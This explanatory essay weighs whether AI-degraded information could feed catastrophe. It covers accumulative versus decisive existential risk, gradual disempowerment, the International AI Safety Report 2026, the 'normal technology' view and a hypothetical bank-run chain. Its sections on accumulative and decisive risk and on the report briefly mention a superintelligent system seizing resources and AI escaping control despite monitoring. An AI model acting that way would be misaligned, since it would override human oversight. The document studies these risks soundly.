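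AI could lower the correction rate by making people worse at checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

AI can also raise the correction rate, for instance by checking every citation in a brief. If it raised the rate in the table from 50 to 90 per cent a month, the 1,000 uncorrected records in the third row would fall to 200. The premise would be wrong if measurements showed that errors were still corrected faster than they were copied as the volume of AI content grew.

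### Disagreement and other dangers

False information can weaken a society's response to danger even if few people believe it. Jalli points out that a handful of mistaken officials or journalists may be enough, and that staff who have to rebut rumours have less time for the emergency. Slow official reporting can also leave a gap for rumours to fill, as Seger argues it did after the Southport attack.

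Even so, a divided society can sometimes manage other dangers. In 1987 governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals while scientists were still working out how those chemicals had damaged the ozone layer over Antarctica. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people who believed false claims about the vaccines refused them and died. Disagreement made the response worse, but more than 200 million Americans had still received a vaccine by the end of 2021.

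A more defensible premise is that such a society manages dangers less well. The premise would be false if places where residents disagree more about basic facts coped with floods and epidemics as well as equally wealthy places where residents disagree less.

AI is a special case because governments would struggle to assess it even if nobody published anything false. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to those risks. They attribute the difficulty partly to companies withholding important information and partly to safety tests that do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

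### A hypothetical chain from a rumour to a lawsuit

The chain of events below is invented, but it draws on a bank-panic scenario that experts worked through in Seger's 2025 workshops. In that scenario, hostile states spread rumours, small but real thefts looked like a cover-up, and emergency support for one bank seemed to confirm people's worst fears.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| A sound British bank's app fails for an hour. Someone posts a forged memo saying the bank is hiding losses. | The bank explains the fault at once, and reporters check the memo before repeating it. |
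| AI accounts spread the claim, and chatbots that search the web repeat it to worried customers. | The platform removes the accounts. Chatbots say that no reliable source has confirmed the claim. |
| The Bank of England denies the claim on video. Some people post an altered copy, and others call the original a deepfake. | The Bank puts the statement on its own website, and several broadcasters film the governor live. |
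| Companies withdraw their deposits, and the bank runs short of cash. | Deposit insurance of up to £120,000 gives most households no reason to leave. The central bank lends cash against the bank's loans. |
| News of the emergency loan seems to prove the rumour true. More customers leave, and a rival buys the bank cheaply. | The central bank lends as much as the bank needs, and an independent reviewer confirms that its loans are good. |
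| Shareholders sue over the sale. Each side submits recordings that the other calls fake. | The court obtains original devices, file logs and matching records from other banks. |

If each of the five transitions has a 50 per cent chance, the rumour ends in a lawsuit about 3 per cent of the time. A check that cut any one of them to 10 per cent would reduce this to 0.6 per cent. Both figures assume that the transitions are independent, but real ones are not, since a customer who thinks the governor's video is fake may also distrust the reviewer.

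Central bank lending is the most robust check because it lets the bank pay customers who ask for their money, even if they disbelieve every official statement. The court's checks come too late to save the bank, but they determine who bears the loss.

Even if every check fails, the result is one lost bank and a long lawsuit, which a country can absorb. The danger would be much greater if several banks failed in the same week, or if officials lost their credibility shortly before they had to order an evacuation.

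### Accumulative and decisive risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes permanent collapse. She compares this process to the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a large total.

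Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust what they are told, governments cannot restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

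In this story, false information helps to prevent a recovery from the blackout but does not cause the blackout itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a similar definition of gradual loss of control, but the path it maps includes lost jobs and people who can't afford to live. Accumulative risk therefore does not have to involve information systems.

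Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that shocks spread, but it does not show that societies would fail to recover. They largely did recover from the pandemic, and global connections also carried vaccines and money.

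The hypothesis is also hard to test because she does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. A calm decade could mean either that society is resilient or that it has not yet reached a threshold. She proposes simulations and monitoring for early warning signs, which would make testing easier.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a catastrophe could happen without false information or a final shock. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and keep their consent. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, competition would push firms and states to replace them, and those reasons would weaken. States funded by oil revenue rather than taxes already tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

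The same argument applies to shared information. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do before dying out. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most material, they could keep such an ideology going without human followers, removing that limit. In law, AI might draft and interpret rules so complicated that citizens could not use them without AI help. People would then have lost control of the law, even if every statute were authentic and every ruling accurate.

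Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in permanent human powerlessness or even extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they suggest what to measure. One measure is the share of American national income that goes to workers, which has been around 60 per cent for over a century. If it stayed near that level as AI became able to do most jobs, the economic part of their argument would look much weaker. They also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much widely read or watched material people still create.

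### Collective knowledge and civic institutions

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika listed "eroded epistemics" as one of eight ways AI could become an existential risk. They feared that personalized disinformation and highly persuasive AI arguments would inflame crowds and undermine collective decisions. This version of the risk depends most on persuasion, and evidence from recent elections gives it little support so far.

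Hartzog and Silbey argue that everyday use of AI inside institutions erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another, even when the AI isn't persuading anyone. A judge who accepts an AI summary, for example, may never argue the case through with her colleagues. Their claim would be wrong if institutions that used AI heavily remained as good at training newcomers and correcting their own mistakes as those that did not.

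| Version | Does it need false information? | Does it need a final shock? | Feared outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | As one cause among several | Yes | Permanent collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Permanent loss of human influence |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Partly, alongside persuasion | Not specified | Failure of collective decisions |
| Hartzog and Silbey | No | No | Destruction of civic institutions |

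### The findings of the International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel. The writing group included Kasirzadeh, Seger, two of Kulveit's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of catastrophic scenarios. The report covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

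Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI content can change beliefs in experiments as effectively as human content. However, they describe real-world manipulation using AI as "documented but not yet widespread", and they found little systematic evidence that it is more effective than manipulation by people. They consider the harm from fraud and other criminal uses of AI well documented, but have limited data on how common or severe it is.

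They discuss the quality of public information in a section on personal autonomy and do not present it as a route to catastrophe. AI may introduce subtle errors and tell users what they want to hear, but it can also make medicine and science easier to understand and help people discuss divisive subjects.

They report deep disagreement about loss of control. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their section on the subject covers AI systems that actively escape control. It leaves out the slower process in which people hand over too many decisions, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The judgement that AI lacked the abilities needed to escape control was about the systems of 2025 and may not hold for those of late 2026.

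### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, since owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. On this view, courts, banks and newspapers will have time to adapt.

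Institutions have survived very high rates of forgery before. By a common estimate, a third of American paper money was counterfeit around the end of the Civil War. The government introduced uniform national notes and in 1865 founded the Secret Service to catch forgers. In the 2000s most email was spam, but filters kept email usable. Filters can also block phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this defence can work whoever wrote the message, so it does not depend on controlling the AI.

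Here too, a larger supply of lies has little effect if people do not want more of them, as Simon, Altay and Mercier argue. Bengio and colleagues note that reaching an audience often costs more than making the content. Chatbots that correct false beliefs also give people a new defence against rumours.

Narayanan and Kapoor list the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and decline of the free press among AI's systemic risks, and consider such risks more important than the usual catastrophic scenarios. They disagree with Kasirzadeh and Kulveit mainly about the pace of change and whether the damage could become permanent.

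In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people who feel threatened organize, strike, vote and boycott.

Jedlička's objection is partly fair. But Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička's own alternative is not reassuring either, because he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

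### Speed and simultaneous change

The main reply to the historical examples is that adaptation took a long time. Counterfeiting had plagued American trade for decades before 1865. ChatGPT, by contrast, grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in about a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also report that adoption probably remains below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the change is slower in some places.

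Slow adoption may favour attackers. A fraudster can start using a new voice cloner the day it appears, while a court has to consult, draft and vote before it changes a rule. Caution inside important institutions, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, delays defences as well as risky uses. Attackers gain less where one company can quickly protect all its users, as an email provider can by updating its filter.

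Earlier forgeries tended to affect one medium at a time. When photographs became easy to alter, a court could still rely on voices, signatures and witnesses who knew the parties. AI now imitates faces, voices and writing together, so fallback checks may fail in the same year as the checks they back up. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies", habits that protect people from a new kind of deception.

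These replies give more reason to expect a difficult transition, but they do not show that the damage would be permanent. A court can still adopt better rules, even if it does so five years late. Some losses are harder to reverse, such as the closure of a town's only newspaper or the retirement of the last people who knew how to do a job without AI.

### A direct path or a weaker response

Information failures could directly cause a catastrophe, or they could make a society less able to survive one with another cause. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance per decade of a crisis as grave as a severe pandemic, and a 2 per cent chance that society would never recover if one happened. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.2 per cent per decade. If unreliable information raises the chance of never recovering to 4 per cent, the risk doubles to 0.4 per cent, even if false reports cause no crises.

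Kulveit and colleagues defend a direct path, in which AI replaces people and false content plays only a small part. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack does the final damage, and poor information matters mainly because it weakens the response. Seger and Jalli also stress that poor information makes crises harder to manage, though both describe rumours that help to start one. Bengio and colleagues do not endorse either path as a forecast.

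Claims of a direct path to extinction need the most support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that financial collapse, failed communications or a regional war would still leave scattered populations able to adapt, so an argument that extinction would follow must also explain why those people could not survive and rebuild. An argument that people would permanently lose power must instead explain why they could not take back the decisions they had handed over.

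The claim about a weaker response requires fewer assumptions and is easier to test. Emergency services already record how many residents leave after an evacuation order. If convincing fake warnings became common and fewer people obeyed the real ones, the decline would appear in those records long before any catastrophe.
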